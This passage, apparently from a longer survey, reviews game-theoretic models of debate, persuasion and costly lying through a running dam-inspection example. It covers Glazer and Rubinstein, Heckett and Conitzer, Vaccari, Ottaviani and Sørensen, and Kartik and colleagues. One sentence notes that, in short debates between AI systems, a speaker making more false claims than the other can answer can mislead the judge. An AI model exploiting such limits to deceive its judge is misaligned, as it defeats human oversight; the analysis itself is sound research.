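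The inspector can work out how much weight to give this admission. Suppose each speaker shows the lowest-numbered result that will win, or the lowest-numbered one he has if none will. If the neighbour answers result 1 with result 3, tests 1 and 2 must favour the owner. The owner then needs only one of the two remaining tests, so the probability that he deserves to win is 75%. If the neighbour answers with result 2 instead, the owner deserves to win in only one of the five possible states. In both cases, the inspector would want to follow her rule even if she were free to drop it after hearing the speeches.

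The inspector does less well in some other equilibria. In one, the owner always shows the first result that favours him, the neighbour shows the next result after it that favours the neighbour, and the inspector treats every test they skip as a concession. She draws correct conclusions about the skipped tests but decides wrongly in seven states.

The debate consistency principle, as Glazer and Rubinstein call it, says that of two opposing arguments, the same one should win whichever comes first. They prove that every optimal rule violates it. Under the rule in the table, the owner wins if he shows result 1 and the neighbour answers with 3, and also if he shows 3 and the neighbour answers with 1. An optimal rule has at most eight winning replies, but five tests form ten pairs, so in some pairs neither result is a winning reply to the other.

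### What students chose to say

Glazer and Rubinstein surveyed students at Tel Aviv University to see whether people choose counterarguments in this way. They asked 38 students to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals. An opponent has just proved that it got worse in Bangkok. The student can prove that it improved in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo and Brussels, but has time for only one of them. Half chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. Another 62 students were given Amsterdam as the opponent's city, and 78% of them chose Brussels. A further 24 students had to choose an argument to open the debate, and no city got more than a third of their votes.

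Rubinstein, in *Economics, Pragmatics and Seven Traps*, reports similar figures from a later survey of about 600 students: 51% chose Manila to counter Bangkok, and 71% chose Brussels to counter Amsterdam.

Students might have preferred the nearby city because they expected education there to follow similar trends. To address this, Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students about two television channels. An expert has written one report for each weekday, saying which channel is better that day. The opponent quotes Tuesday's report, and the student can answer with Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69% chose Wednesday's. This doesn't fully rule out the explanation based on similarity, since students may also think a channel's programmes are similar on consecutive days.

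In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, Glazer and Rubinstein also ask students about a band. A friend praises the musician on the far left, and the student can reply that either the next musician or the fourth from the left was terrible. About 66% thought the reply about the next musician was more persuasive.

All these questions ask what people would say to persuade somebody else, so they show only indirectly how a judge would react. Rubinstein also put people in the judge's position, with a question modelled on the best rule for one speaker. An exam has three questions on one page and two on another, and an examinee has time to answer two questions of his choice. Under the rule, two correct answers from the same page should be better evidence than one from each page that he could answer at least three. Of 1,300 respondents, 28% found two answers from the three-question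 page more persuasive, 19% found one from each page more persuasive, and more than half saw no difference. Rubinstein accepts that this last result could count against the theory.

### Rules that people can put into words

Nobody seems to use rules like the one in the table of winning replies. Glazer and Rubinstein think this is because people state their rules in ordinary language, which has no natural way to describe such rules. In the example of the five capitals, people would naturally divide the cities into those in the Far East and those elsewhere. If a rule can refer only to this division, the best one for two speakers who take turns requires the reply to come from the same region as the opening argument. This rule leads to seven mistakes, while a judge who hears only one speaker can make just four by asking for two cities from the same region.

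Other simple ways of describing the cases lead to different numbers of mistakes. Glazer and Rubinstein find that if speakers can say only whether one case is next to another in a row, the best rule is to require a reply about an adjacent case, which leads to five mistakes. If they can say only that one case ranks above or below another, the best rule leads to ten. The judge must therefore be able to announce a sufficiently detailed rule to be sure that hearing the speakers in turn works better than hearing just one of them.

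### Telling the sides apart by what they can argue

In Heckett and Conitzer's example, a politician also has time for only a few arguments and hears four examples from each of two economists. In their model, the arguments available to each speaker can depend on the state in any way, and the right decision need not follow a majority. The judge first announces each speaker's chance of winning for every possible pair of choices. Each speaker then picks one argument or says nothing, and both choose simultaneously.

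A debate with several rounds also fits this description if each "argument" is a complete plan for what to say in every situation. But the number of plans can be enormous. The judge also sees only the replies a speaker actually makes, so she may be unable to enforce a rule that depends on the whole plan.

Heckett and Conitzer define three classes of game:

- In a *common knowledge debate game*, each speaker knows what the other can argue. The two sides may have quite different arguments available, and a wrong decision may cost the judge more in some states than in others.
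- In a *common knowledge distinguishing debate game*, the speakers still know each other's arguments, but the judge initially has no reason to favour either of them. She only wants to pick the one who deserves to win.
- In a *private information distinguishing debate game*, the judge has the same task, but neither speaker is told what the other can argue.

In all three classes, a computer can work out how often a given rule picks the wrong speaker quickly relative to the size of the game's full description. Finding a good rule is much harder. Deciding whether any rule is always right is NP-complete in all three classes. Heckett and Conitzer prove this by turning a logical formula into a debate. One speaker assigns "true" or "false" to a variable, and the other picks a variable to make one part of the formula true. A rule that always picks the right winner exists exactly when some assignment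 makes the whole formula true.

Even checking a rule can be impractical if the game is large. The politician recognises 200 historical periods from which an economist might draw examples, so there are about 65 million possible sets of four. Stating her rule in full would require a table with 65 million rows and 65 million columns.

The best rule may also decide some debates at random. In one of Heckett and Conitzer's games, a rule that sometimes gives the speakers equal chances of winning is wrong 5% of the time, while every rule without randomness is wrong at least 5.6% of the time.

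### How often the wrong side wins

A judge can accept a small risk of error instead of searching for a perfect rule. Heckett and Conitzer show that accepting this risk works well if the speaker who deserves to win has many more arguments than the other.

If the speakers know each other's arguments, the judge can randomly highlight a few possible arguments for each side. A highlighted argument beats one that is not highlighted. Before the debate, she tosses a coin for each pair of opposing highlighted arguments to decide which one wins, and publishes all the results.

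Suppose the deserving speaker can make X of the highlighted arguments and his opponent can make Y. Each of his arguments beats all Y of the opponent's with probability 2^−Y, so the probability that none of them does is (1 − 2^−Y)^X. This is tiny if X is large and Y is small.

In the minimum-wage example, Heckett and Conitzer highlight each set of four with a probability of about 0.0045. On average, the stronger economist then has about 162 highlighted sets and the weaker one has about 0.3. The politician picks the right economist at least 99.99% of the time. More generally, as the ratio between the two speakers' numbers of arguments grows, the smallest achievable error falls faster than one over any power of that ratio.

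To use this rule, the stronger economist must know which sets his opponent can submit, so that he can choose a set that beats them all. If he doesn't know, the judge can instead use the random ranking described earlier, under which each speaker submits his highest-ranked argument. If the deserving speaker has w arguments and the other has l, the deserving speaker loses with probability l/(w + l).

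When speakers do not know each other's arguments, no rule can do much better than the ranking in general. Heckett and Conitzer construct games in which the deserving speaker has m arguments, the other has n, and every rule is wrong at least n/(2m) of the time. If the deserving speaker has 100 times as many arguments, the ranking is wrong about 1% of the time, and in some games no rule gets below 0.5%. In these games, the weaker speaker can choose an argument as if he had all m. He has the chosen argument with probability n/m, and his opponent cannot tell in advance which ones he has.

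Extra arguments can even hurt the speaker who deserves to win. Suppose that each speaker has one move from rock-paper-scissors, and the deserving speaker always has the move that beats the other's. He can work out his opponent's move from his own, and a judge who uses the ordinary rules of the game always picks the right winner. If the deserving speaker has all three moves instead, he no longer knows which one his opponent has, and under any rule the judge is wrong at least one time in six.

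All these bounds assume that the side that is right can find more arguments than the other side. If both can find equally many, then in some games no rule is better than tossing a coin.

### What silence means when time is short

The judge can learn from what a speaker leaves out only if she considers how much he could say. Rubinstein tested this with a card game. A player draws one card from each of two packs numbered 1 to 100 and wants the judge to believe that they add up to more than 100. He may show only one card, and he shows a 59. He would have shown his higher card, so the other is probably no higher than 59, and the chance that the total exceeds 100 is 18 in 59, or about 31%. A judge who ignored how he chose the card would put the chance at 59%, which favors the player. Of more than 1,500 respondents, 57% guessed that the total did not exceed 100.

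If the speaker had been allowed to show both cards and had still shown only the 59, the judge could have been nearly certain that the total was 100 or less, because otherwise the speaker would have shown the other card too.

Similarly, the politician learns nothing when an economist doesn't offer a fifth example, because her rules allow only four. But if she uses the highlighting rule, she learns something when an economist doesn't submit a highlighted set, because the weaker economist has none about 73% of the time, while the stronger one almost always has one.

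Default acceptance can therefore mislead a judge if one speaker makes more claims than the other has time to answer, which can also happen in short debates between AI systems. Suppose the owner says that tests 1, 2 and 3 all favour him when none does, and the neighbour has time to show only one result. If the inspector treats the three claims separately, she rejects one and believes the other two. If she treats them as a single claim, as in Glazer and Rubinstein's debate about three named tests, one result refutes it. This works in their model because the speakers know every result. Otherwise, an owner who misread one result could lose even if most of the tests favoured him.

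## When lies are costly but cannot be disproved

Suppose the inspector must still decide whether the dam needs repairs, but neither speaker has any evidence. Each can only file a report stating the dam's safety score. The dam needs repairs if its score is below zero and is sound otherwise. Both speakers know the true score, and nobody can disprove a false report. If the speakers lost nothing by lying, their reports would be cheap talk, and the inspector would learn nothing from them because the speakers have opposite aims.

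False reports often have a cost, though, such as the time spent making the figures look right or the risk to the speaker's reputation, and bigger lies usually cost more. *Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari 2021) studies two speakers with conflicting interests who face such costs and report at the same time. One of its examples, with the numbers scaled up, fits the dam. Getting the decision he wants is worth $100,000 to each speaker, and a report costs him $1,000 for every point by which it differs from the true score. Each positive score is as likely as the negative score of the same size.

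No speaker would pay more than $100,000 for a lie, so no report is more than 100 points from the true score. Vaccari defines a speaker's "reach" as the most extreme report that speaker could afford. If the true score is 25, the owner's reach is 125 and the neighbour's is −75.

### Reports filed at the same time

The speakers cannot both tell the truth in every state, because one of them would sometimes gain by lying. Suppose both were expected to tell the truth, but the owner reported 10 and the neighbour reported −10. If the inspector would then pass the dam, the owner of a dam scoring −10 can pay $20,000 to report 10 and get a decision worth $100,000. If she would order repairs, the neighbour of a dam scoring 10 can gain in the same way by reporting −10.

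The inspector can still make the right decision every time if she lets the owner exaggerate. Suppose she passes the dam only if the owner reports at least 100. The owner of a dam scoring between 0 and 100 reports 100, which costs him at most $100,000. If the score is negative, reporting 100 would cost him more than the decision is worth, so he tells the truth. The neighbour cannot affect the decision, so he saves money by always reporting the true score, and the inspector learns it from him.

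The equilibrium requires the inspector to believe something implausible when the owner does something unexpected. Suppose the true score is 25 and the owner reports 25 instead of 100. The neighbour also reports 25. To keep the owner paying to exaggerate, the inspector must order repairs, which makes sense only if she thinks the score is probably negative. But the neighbour wants repairs, so if the score were negative, he would have paid to file a false report that hurt his own case. A much more natural explanation is that the neighbour told the truth as usual and the owner tried to save $75,000. If the inspector reasons this way, she passes the dam, so the owner has no reason to exaggerate and the equilibrium breaks down.

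Vaccari proves that every equilibrium in which the inspector always decides correctly has this flaw. His test, taken from Bagwell and Ramey, is that she should not blame two speakers for a surprise that one could have caused. The same equilibria also fail if she misreads reports, however rarely. The one exception is when the neighbour can stay silent for free. He can then stay silent in every state, so no report from him ever contradicts her suspicions about the owner. Even a tiny cost of silence removes this exception, because a speaker who is being ignored would then rather file a true report.

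To find an equilibrium that survives, Vaccari makes two assumptions about the inspector's beliefs. First, when one report is positive and the other negative, raising either makes her more inclined to pass the dam. Second, she is exactly undecided if both speakers report 0, or if the owner reports 100 and the neighbour −100. A report of 100 would not be worth its cost to the owner if the score were negative, and −100 would not be worth its cost to the neighbour if the score were positive, so together these reports suggest a score of zero. Under these assumptions, there is always an equilibrium and essentially only one, which he calls the adversarial equilibrium.

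In the dam example, if both reports have the same sign, the inspector then accepts what they agree on. Otherwise, she sides with whichever speaker files the more extreme report. If the true score is 50 or more, the neighbour would have to report less than −50 to win. That costs more than $100,000, so both speakers tell the truth.

If the score is 25, the neighbour can gain by lying. His lie works only if he reports a score below −25, and he can go as low as −75. The owner can protect himself by exaggerating too, and the neighbour then has to exaggerate more, until the owner's report is so high that the neighbour tells the truth instead. But then the owner has no need to exaggerate, and once he stops, the neighbour can gain by lying again. Both speakers therefore have to be unpredictable, and each tells the truth half the time. When the owner lies, he is equally likely to report any score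 between 25 and 75, and when the neighbour lies, any score between −75 and −25.

The neighbour wins whenever he lies and the owner tells the truth, and half the time when both lie. So the inspector orders needless repairs in 37.5% of cases. The speakers spend $50,000 on lies on average, and the neighbour spends three quarters of that. Half the time, the neighbour admits that the score is 25 and the inspector learns the exact score. Her error rate is close to 50% for scores near 0 and falls to 0% at 50 and −50.

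If the cost of lying grows faster than the size of the lie, the speakers tell big lies more often than small ones. This is because the owner's lies must keep the neighbour indifferent between exaggerating and exaggerating a little more. Each extra point of exaggeration costs the neighbour more than the last, so it must also defeat more of the owner's reports.

### How the first report sets the burden of proof

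Vaccari (2022), in *Efficient Communication in Organizations*, lets the speakers report in turn, each in the hearing of the other. He calls this arrangement *public advocacy* when their interests conflict. In the dam example, with the owner speaking first, the inspector can decide as follows:

- If the owner reports a score below zero, she orders repairs, whatever the neighbour says.
- If the owner reports zero or more, she passes the dam unless the neighbour reports −100 or less.

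The figure of −100 is the neighbour's reach when the true score is zero. Reporting −100 for a dam that scores zero would cost him $100,000, exactly what the decision is worth, and reporting it for a dam with a positive score would cost more. He can therefore profit from this report only if the dam needs repairs. The report may be false, since the true score may be only −25, but it proves that the score is negative.

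| True score | Owner's report | Neighbour's best reply | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 25, because −100 would cost $125,000 | pass |
| −25 | 25, at a cost of $50,000 | −100, at a cost of $75,000 | repair |
| −25 | −25 | −25, because he has already won | repair |

The owner of a dam scoring −25 knows that if he claims 25, the neighbour will pay $75,000 to win $100,000. His lie would cost him $50,000 and achieve nothing, so he tells the truth. The neighbour then has no reason to lie either. If the owner reports a negative score, the neighbour gets his repairs for free, and if the owner truthfully reports a positive one, overturning the claim would cost the neighbour too much. Both speakers tell the truth in every state and nobody spends anything.

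This is close to default acceptance, except that the neighbour refutes a claim with a report that would be too costly to make if the claim were true, rather than with evidence that could not exist if it were true. Vaccari compares the neighbour's task to proving a case "beyond a reasonable doubt". The result does not depend on which speaker goes first. If the neighbour went first and reported a negative score, the owner would have to report 100 to save his dam from repairs.

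The neighbour must hear the owner's report before filing his own. If they reported at the same time under this rule, the neighbour of a dam scoring −25 would not know whether the owner had lied. To be sure of getting the repairs, he would have to pay for a report of −100 even when the owner was honest.

The inspector's beliefs are also easier to defend here than in the simultaneous case. Suppose the owner reports 25 and the neighbour replies with −25. The inspector passes the dam, and she can explain the disagreement as a departure from the equilibrium by the neighbour alone. If the owner had lied about a failing dam, the neighbour would have answered with −100 or less.

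However, to decide how low a report to require, she has to know how much the decision is worth to the neighbour and how much his lies cost him. If she required only a report of −50, the neighbour of a sound dam scoring 25 could pay $75,000 to get it repaired needlessly. If she required −200, the owner of a dam scoring −25 could safely claim that it was sound, because refuting him would cost the neighbour $175,000. Lipman's judge instead had to know what evidence exists in each state.

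Vaccari shows that the speakers don't need a scale of scores. They could say only "sound" or "unsound", as long as the neighbour can also make one stronger statement that costs him more than the decision is worth if the dam is sound, and less if it is not. A sworn statement might work this way if perjury is punished often enough. If every lie costs more than the decision is worth, the inspector needs no such statement, because everyone tells the truth under any speaking schedule.

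The theorem also shows only that a truthful equilibrium exists, and there can be others. For example, the inspector could still insist that the owner report at least 100, and the owner would go back to paying for exaggerations. That equilibrium again requires her to distrust a neighbour who speaks against his own interest, but the theorem alone does not rule it out.

### Collusion and the simplest protocol

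Vaccari calls an arrangement efficient if it has an equilibrium in which everyone does as well as they would if the inspector already knew the score. This is stricter than full revelation, because it also rules out spending money or time on lies. A company may get the right answer from its managers and still lose the month they spent preparing misleading figures.

With only one speaker, the outcome is never efficient. If the inspector believed every report, the owner would lie about a dam that scored just below zero. If she instead required an exaggerated report before passing a dam, he would have to bear the cost of exaggerating even when the dam was sound.

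Surprisingly, two speakers can be enough to reveal the truth even if they want the same decision. Suppose the inspector hears privately from the owner and from a hotel keeper who also wants the dam passed, and she orders repairs if their reports differ. Neither can gain by lying alone, so telling the truth is an equilibrium. But they can easily meet beforehand and, if the score is −25, agree to report 25. Each then pays $50,000 for a decision worth $100,000, and neither wants to back out, because a mismatch would lead to repairs.

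An equilibrium is *coalition-proof* if no group of speakers can improve on it through an agreement of this kind, which its members would keep without a contract. Vaccari applies this test to each way of consulting two or more speakers:

| How they report | Speakers who want the same decision | Speakers who want opposite decisions |
|---|---|---|
| at the same time or privately | truthful equilibria exist, but collusion breaks them | no truthful equilibrium with two speakers; with more, collusion breaks any that exist |
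| in turn and publicly | collusion breaks any truthful equilibrium | a truthful equilibrium survives collusion |

Speaking in turn does not help with the owner and the hotel keeper, because the hotel keeper can repeat the owner's lie. The owner and the neighbour have nothing to agree on, because any change in the decision that helps one hurts the other, and there is no spending on lies that they could agree to cut.

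This protection does not extend to bribes, because the speakers in the model can discuss what they will say but cannot pay each other. In practice, a secret deal over the neighbour's farm could still defeat the inspector.

Public advocacy is the only *minimal* arrangement that is both efficient and coalition-proof. Vaccari calls an arrangement minimal if it specifies only whether the speakers want the same decision and whether they report publicly or privately. Each speaker reports once, and there are no rebuttals or mediators. Many more complicated arrangements would also work. For example, the inspector could hear the owner and the neighbour and then invite ten more people to speak, who would all tell the truth because nothing they said could affect the decision. Full revelation requires rebuttals in Krishna and Morgan's model, where lying has no cost, but the cost of lying makes them unnecessary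 here.

The uniqueness result also depends on the inspector having only two options. If she could choose from a continuous range and commit to punishing both speakers severely whenever their reports differed, simultaneous reports from opponents could be efficient and resist collusion too. The speakers must also know the score exactly, because speakers who are unsure of it can disagree honestly.

### When a second speaker helps

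An inspector can't always make people speak in turn. Newspapers, for example, publish when they like. In *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, Sanesi and Vaccari (2026) ask whether a judge who hears one biased speaker should also want to hear another with the opposite bias, when both report at the same time.

Whether a second speaker helps the inspector depends on which equilibria one compares. When only the owner speaks, an inspector who demands a report of 100 never makes a mistake. If she accepts 50 instead, the owner reports exactly 50 for every score from −50 to 50, and she passes all those dams. If all scores in that range are equally likely, she is wrong about half of them. In the adversarial equilibrium with two speakers, she would be wrong about a third, so a second speaker helps an inspector who accepts 50 but harms one who demands 100.

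To compare one speaker with two fairly, Sanesi and Vaccari impose the same conditions on the judge's beliefs in both cases. She considers only scores at which both reports would have been worth making and any misstatement would have favoured the speaker who made it. Higher reports make her more inclined to pass the dam. A report does not become more convincing just because speakers often use it. If the owner's usual report is 50, she must be as suspicious of it as of reports just below 50. These conditions select the lenient inspector's equilibrium with one speaker and the adversarial equilibrium with two.

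On this comparison, the second speaker helps the judge if the two speakers mirror each other, as the owner and neighbour do. He also helps if he has enough to lose by lying, because he then seldom misleads her, while the first speaker still has to worry about being contradicted.

Decisions that are better for the judge can still leave the group worse off overall. If the owner gains far more from avoiding repairs than the inspector and the neighbour lose, a lie that gets a slightly unsafe dam passed can raise everyone's combined payoff, even after subtracting the cost of the lie. Sanesi and Vaccari give conditions under which the combined payoff is therefore higher with one speaker than with two.

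They also prove that full revelation is possible when at least three speakers report at the same time, whatever their biases. This relies on an assumption they call *unilateral consistency*, under which the judge is certain that a report is true if all the speakers, or all but one, make it. If the others tell the truth, a speaker who lies doesn't change the judge's belief and is worse off for lying, so each speaker does best to be honest too.

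The result depends almost entirely on unilateral consistency, which is a strong assumption. Suppose the owner, the hotel keeper and the neighbour report on a dam scoring −25. If the owner and the hotel keeper both say 25, the inspector is certain that the score is 25. No report from the neighbour, however costly, can change her mind, whereas under public advocacy a report of −100 would have been enough. Sanesi and Vaccari state that their result does not cover coordinated lies, and that other equilibria may exist. They also do not show that the truthful equilibrium meets the conditions they used to compare one speaker with two. Those conditions require the judge to respond to each speaker's report, but under unilateral consistency she ignores a lone dissenter.

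### One adviser against two in the laboratory

Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari tested whether a second speaker helps real people in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (2024). In their experiment, 192 students at the University of Trento played 30 rounds online in groups of three, with new groups each round. The computer drew a whole number between −100 and 100, usually fairly close to zero, and showed it to two speakers. The judge then guessed whether it was positive or negative.

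One speaker always wanted the judge to guess "positive" and the other "negative". A speaker earned 1,200 points if the judge made the guess he wanted and 400 otherwise. He lost about 8.3 points for each unit by which he misreported the number, so he could gain from a lie of up to 96 units. The judge earned 600 points for a correct guess and 200 for a wrong one. Some students played a version in which both speakers reported privately to the judge, and others played one in which only the first speaker reported while the second watched.

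| | One speaker | Two speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses | 72.2% | 74.0% |
| Truthful reports | 56.5% | 49.2% |
| Points spent on lies, per group and round | 86 | 182 |

The second speaker barely improved the judge's accuracy, and the difference in judges' earnings was not statistically significant. Each speaker spent about as much on lies as a lone speaker did, so total spending on lies roughly doubled. The average payoffs add up to about 2,003 points per round for a group with one speaker and 1,914 for a group with two. In a regression, Albertazzi and colleagues found that competition significantly reduced speakers' earnings and the group's total earnings. The loss was greatest when the number was near zero, where both sides could most easily afford to lie.

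The judges guessed correctly 95% of the time when both reports had the same sign, but only 49% of the time, no better than chance, when the signs differed. In those cases the theory recommends following the more extreme report. That requires treating the size of each claim as evidence, which many judges did not do consistently.

Even so, judges with two speakers guessed correctly more often than the 62% predicted by the adversarial equilibrium. The speakers were more honest than predicted, reporting a number with the wrong sign in 41% to 46% of the cases where doing so might have helped them, rather than 60%. Albertazzi and colleagues suggest that people may dislike lying for reasons other than losing points. The judges still did far worse than in the equilibria where they always guess correctly.

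None of this tests public advocacy, because the two speakers could not hear each other. Albertazzi and colleagues had planned a version in which the speakers reported in turn, but lacked the funding to run it. The closest evidence they cite is an experiment by Minozzi and Woon in which experts spoke in turn and lying cost nothing. Adding a second expert did not lead to better-informed decisions. But public advocacy depends on the second speaker being able to make an expensive report, which is impossible when lies are free.

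## Speakers who know only part of the truth, or none of it

Suppose the owner, the hotel keeper and the neighbour take part in a debate about a medium-grade dam. The owner knows that the wall leaks but says the dam is high grade. The hotel keeper has a photograph of the leak but keeps quiet, because a high grade suits the hotel keeper too. The neighbour wants a low grade and would refute the owner, but he doesn't know about the leak. Nobody objects, so the inspector grades the dam high.

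Default acceptance also failed when the owner had the only copy of the leak log. In that case the neighbour knew the claim was false and could have told the inspector where to look, whereas this neighbour doesn't know there is anything to find.

When knowledge is spread among the speakers, the judge has to combine what they know and decide how much to infer from their agreement or silence.

### Experts who echo each other

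Agreement can mislead the inspector even when nobody has a stake in the decision. *Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) studies experts who care only about their reputation for being well informed. Suppose four engineers advise her on whether the dam needs repairs. Each has run a private test that gives the right answer with a known probability r. They speak in turn, and each says what their test showed but can't prove it. Later everybody learns whether the dam needed repairs and thinks better or worse of each engineer accordingly.

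Let q be the probability that the dam needs repairs, given everything the engineers have said so far. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the next engineer can credibly report a test result only if q lies between 1 − r and r. When q is above r, an engineer whose test result is "sound" still thinks that the dam probably needs repairs and that the test was probably wrong. Reporting that result would probably look bad later, so the engineer says "repairs" whatever the test showed, which economists call herding. The inspector understands this and learns nothing from the statement.

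Odds make the process easier to follow. A result from an engineer who is right with probability r multiplies the odds in its favour by r/(1 − r). An engineer is credible as long as the current odds, whichever side they favour, are no longer than that engineer's own multiplier. Ottaviani and Sørensen give an example with these four experts:

| Engineer | Chance that the test is right | Multiplier |
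|---|---|---|
| A | 5/8 | 1.67 |
| B | 9/14 | 1.80 |
| C | 25/34 | 2.78 |
| D | 5/6 | 5.00 |

Suppose the odds start out even, the tests of A, B and C all say "repairs", and D's test says "sound". If the inspector could see all four results, the odds would be 1.67 × 1.80 × 2.78 / 5, or about 1.67 to 1 in favour of repairs. What she actually concludes depends on the order in which the engineers speak:

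| Step | Order A, B, C, D | Order A, B, D, C |
|---|---|---|
| After A and B say "repairs" | 3 to 1 for repairs | 3 to 1 for repairs |
| Third speaker | C echoes them, still 3 to 1 | D says "sound", 5 to 3 against repairs |
| Fourth speaker | D says "sound", 5 to 3 against repairs | C says "repairs", 5 to 3 for repairs |

In the first order, C's multiplier of 2.78 is too small for odds of 3 to 1, so the inspector never learns C's result. In the second order, D has already brought the odds back to a level at which C is credible.

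The first order does surprisingly badly because D's opinion always decides the outcome. The inspector is therefore wrong one time in six, exactly as if she had asked only D. The second order overrules D when the other three tests all disagree with D's, which lowers the inspector's error rate to 14.7%.

An inspector who only counts supporters does even worse. After A, B and C have all said "repairs", she would put the odds at more than 8 to 1, even though C would have said "repairs" whatever the test result.

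### Who should speak first

The Talmud has the lesser judges speak first in capital cases, so that they don't defer to their seniors. Ottaviani and Sørensen find good reason not to start with the best-informed expert. In the example, if D speaks first, the odds become 5 to 1 one way or the other, and nobody who speaks afterwards is credible. This would do no harm if D's test outweighed the other three combined, but it doesn't.

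Starting with the worst informed is safer but not always best. When the odds start out even, the results depend on the size of the committee:

- With two experts, hearing the weaker one first always leads to the right decision, meaning the one that all the test results together support.
- With three, the best order is from worst to best if the best outweighs the other two combined. Otherwise it is the middle one, then the best, then the worst.
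- With four, some order always leads to the right decision, but which one depends on their relative abilities.
- With five or more, there may be no such order.

A simple improvement on the Talmudic rule is to hear the experts from worst to best, but leave anyone who might only echo the others until the end. This leads to the right decision if only one expert has to wait.

Five experts run into trouble when their abilities are so similar that any three outweigh any two. If the first two agree, the other three repeat what they said, even if their own tests all indicate the opposite. Choosing each speaker based on what the earlier ones said doesn't help either.

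Larger groups do little better. Suppose many engineers speak in turn, and each is right 60% of the time. If the first two disagree, the odds return to even and the next two start afresh. As soon as a pair agrees, everybody else follows. A pair is right together 36% of the time and wrong together 16% of the time, so the group settles on the truth in 36 out of 52 cases, or about 69%, however many engineers there are. If 101 of them reported privately instead, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

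Replacing an engineer with a better one can even make the inspector's decisions worse, because a stronger early speaker can keep more of the later speakers from revealing what they know. Ottaviani and Sørensen construct a committee of five in which this happens, although the inspector chooses the best speaking order both before and after the replacement.

Private reports solve the problem when the odds start out even, because every engineer is then credible. They can fail if the inspector already leans one way. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that the dam needs repairs, A is right 65% of the time and B is right 75% of the time. In a private report, A would say "repairs" whatever A had found. If B speaks first and says "sound", the chance that the dam needs repairs falls to 44%. A is then credible, and A's result could change the decision. If B says "repairs", A echoes B, but A's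 result could not have changed the decision.

Experts with a stake in the decision can also keep a debate going. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that when opinion has shifted towards repairs, someone with an interest in avoiding them may be credible when a neutral expert is not. But the inspector learns nothing from a speaker who would oppose repairs whatever the test showed.

### What a rival's silence is worth

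The engineers had no proof. Now suppose speakers can show evidence, but each has different evidence or none. The owner says the dam is sound and the neighbour says nothing. Under default acceptance, the inspector believes the owner. How confident should the inspector be that the dam is sound?

Kartik and colleagues analyse speakers who may have evidence, which they can hide but not forge. In an invented example of their model, the dam is equally likely to be sound or unsound. The neighbour has a test report with probability 75%, and if he has none, he cannot prove it. The report gives the probability that the dam is sound, and all values from 0% to 100% are equally likely. He wants the inspector's estimate of this probability to be as low as possible.

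He shows the report if it is below some threshold and otherwise hides it. Suppose the threshold is 67%. The neighbour has no report 25% of the time, and he hides a report above 67% another 25% of the time. The probability that the dam is sound is 50% in the first case and averages 83% in the second. When he is silent, the inspector can't tell these cases apart, so her estimate is 67%. A neighbour whose report gives exactly 67% therefore doesn't care whether he shows it, which confirms that 67% is the threshold.

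His silence has raised her estimate from 50% to 67%. It supports the owner's claim, but much less strongly than default acceptance assumes.

If messages are free, the neighbour uses the same threshold however many other speakers there are. Kartik and colleagues assume that each speaker's evidence is independent of the others' given the true state. Whatever the others show, the inspector will then end up with a lower estimate if she starts from a lower one, so the neighbour does whatever would lower her estimate most if he were the only speaker.

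Costs change this. Suppose the neighbour needs a lawyer to show the report, and the fee matters as much to him as 15 points on the inspector's estimate. His threshold for showing it falls to 50%. If he stays silent, she now estimates 65%, so showing a report of 50% lowers her estimate by 15 points, just enough to cover the fee.

Speakers can also be penalised for hiding evidence. Kartik and colleagues mention a $70 million fine that a US regulator imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report death and injury claims. If the neighbour instead loses 15 points for hiding a report, his threshold rises to 80%.

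Suppose a neutral surveyor also has an even chance of discovering whether the dam is sound, and always announces what he finds. Take first the case where showing a report is costly and the neighbour's report supports an estimate of 50%. If he hides it, the inspector's estimate stays at 65% when the surveyor fails, and the neighbour expects it to average 50% when the surveyor succeeds. Showing the report therefore gains him only 7.5 points on average, so he no longer pays the lawyer. If hiding is costly instead, the surveyor can lead the neighbour to show a report he would otherwise have hidden. Hiding a report that supports an estimate of 80% gains him only half as much as before, which no longer justifies the penalty.

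| What costs the neighbour 15 points | He shows reports below, without surveyor | He shows reports below, with surveyor | Estimate after silence, without surveyor | Estimate after silence, if the surveyor also finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Showing a report | 50% | 30% | 65% | 60% |
| Hiding a report | 80% | 90% | 65% | 60% |

*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) proves the general principle. When two people start with different beliefs, each expects further evidence to bring the other's belief closer to their own, and expects better evidence to bring it closer still. If messages are free, a neighbour at the threshold already agrees with the estimate the inspector forms from his silence, so the surveyor has no disagreement to reduce.

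So when rebuttal is burdensome, an unchallenged claim deserves less confidence if other critics might have spoken too. In the example, 60% of silent neighbours are hiding a report when there is no surveyor, compared with 68% when there is one. Some of those reports say that the dam is probably unsound. Kartik and colleagues find the same effect between speakers who want opposite things, so it doesn't depend on free-riding, where each critic leaves the work to somebody else.

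When hiding a report is expensive, a silent neighbour usually has no report to show. Only 38% of silent neighbours are hiding one, or 23% if there is a surveyor. The inspector still shouldn't treat this silence as agreement, because a neighbour who has never tested the dam can't vouch for it.

Kartik and colleagues give an example in which adding a second speaker leaves the judge worse off. Each speaker has evidence 80% of the time. The evidence is proof 30% of the time and otherwise a hint that is right 70% of the time. Showing it carries a penalty equal to 36 points on the judge's estimate. A single speaker shows both favourable hints and favourable proof, but two opposed speakers show only proof, and the judge's average squared error rises from 0.1864 to 0.19. Raising the penalty to 38 points can help the judge, because there is then an equilibrium in which she does as well as with a single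 speaker.

Whether the evidence is independent also matters. Suppose there is only one report, and the owner and the neighbour each may or may not have a copy. Even if messages are free, each now hides more than he would alone. When both are silent, the inspector lowers her estimate because the owner may be hiding a bad report. This makes silence more attractive to the neighbour.

### An expert and an impostor

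So far, the judge has known how well informed each speaker is likely to be. Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, consider two speakers, one who knows the state and one who knows nothing about it. Both speakers know who the expert is, but the judge doesn't. She must choose one of them and wants to choose the expert, while each speaker only wants to be chosen.

Suppose two engineers report the dam's safety score, which is equally likely to be anything from −100 to 100. The inspector has a gauge whose reading is within 50 points of the true score, with all errors in that range equally likely. The engineers report at the same time, without knowing the reading.

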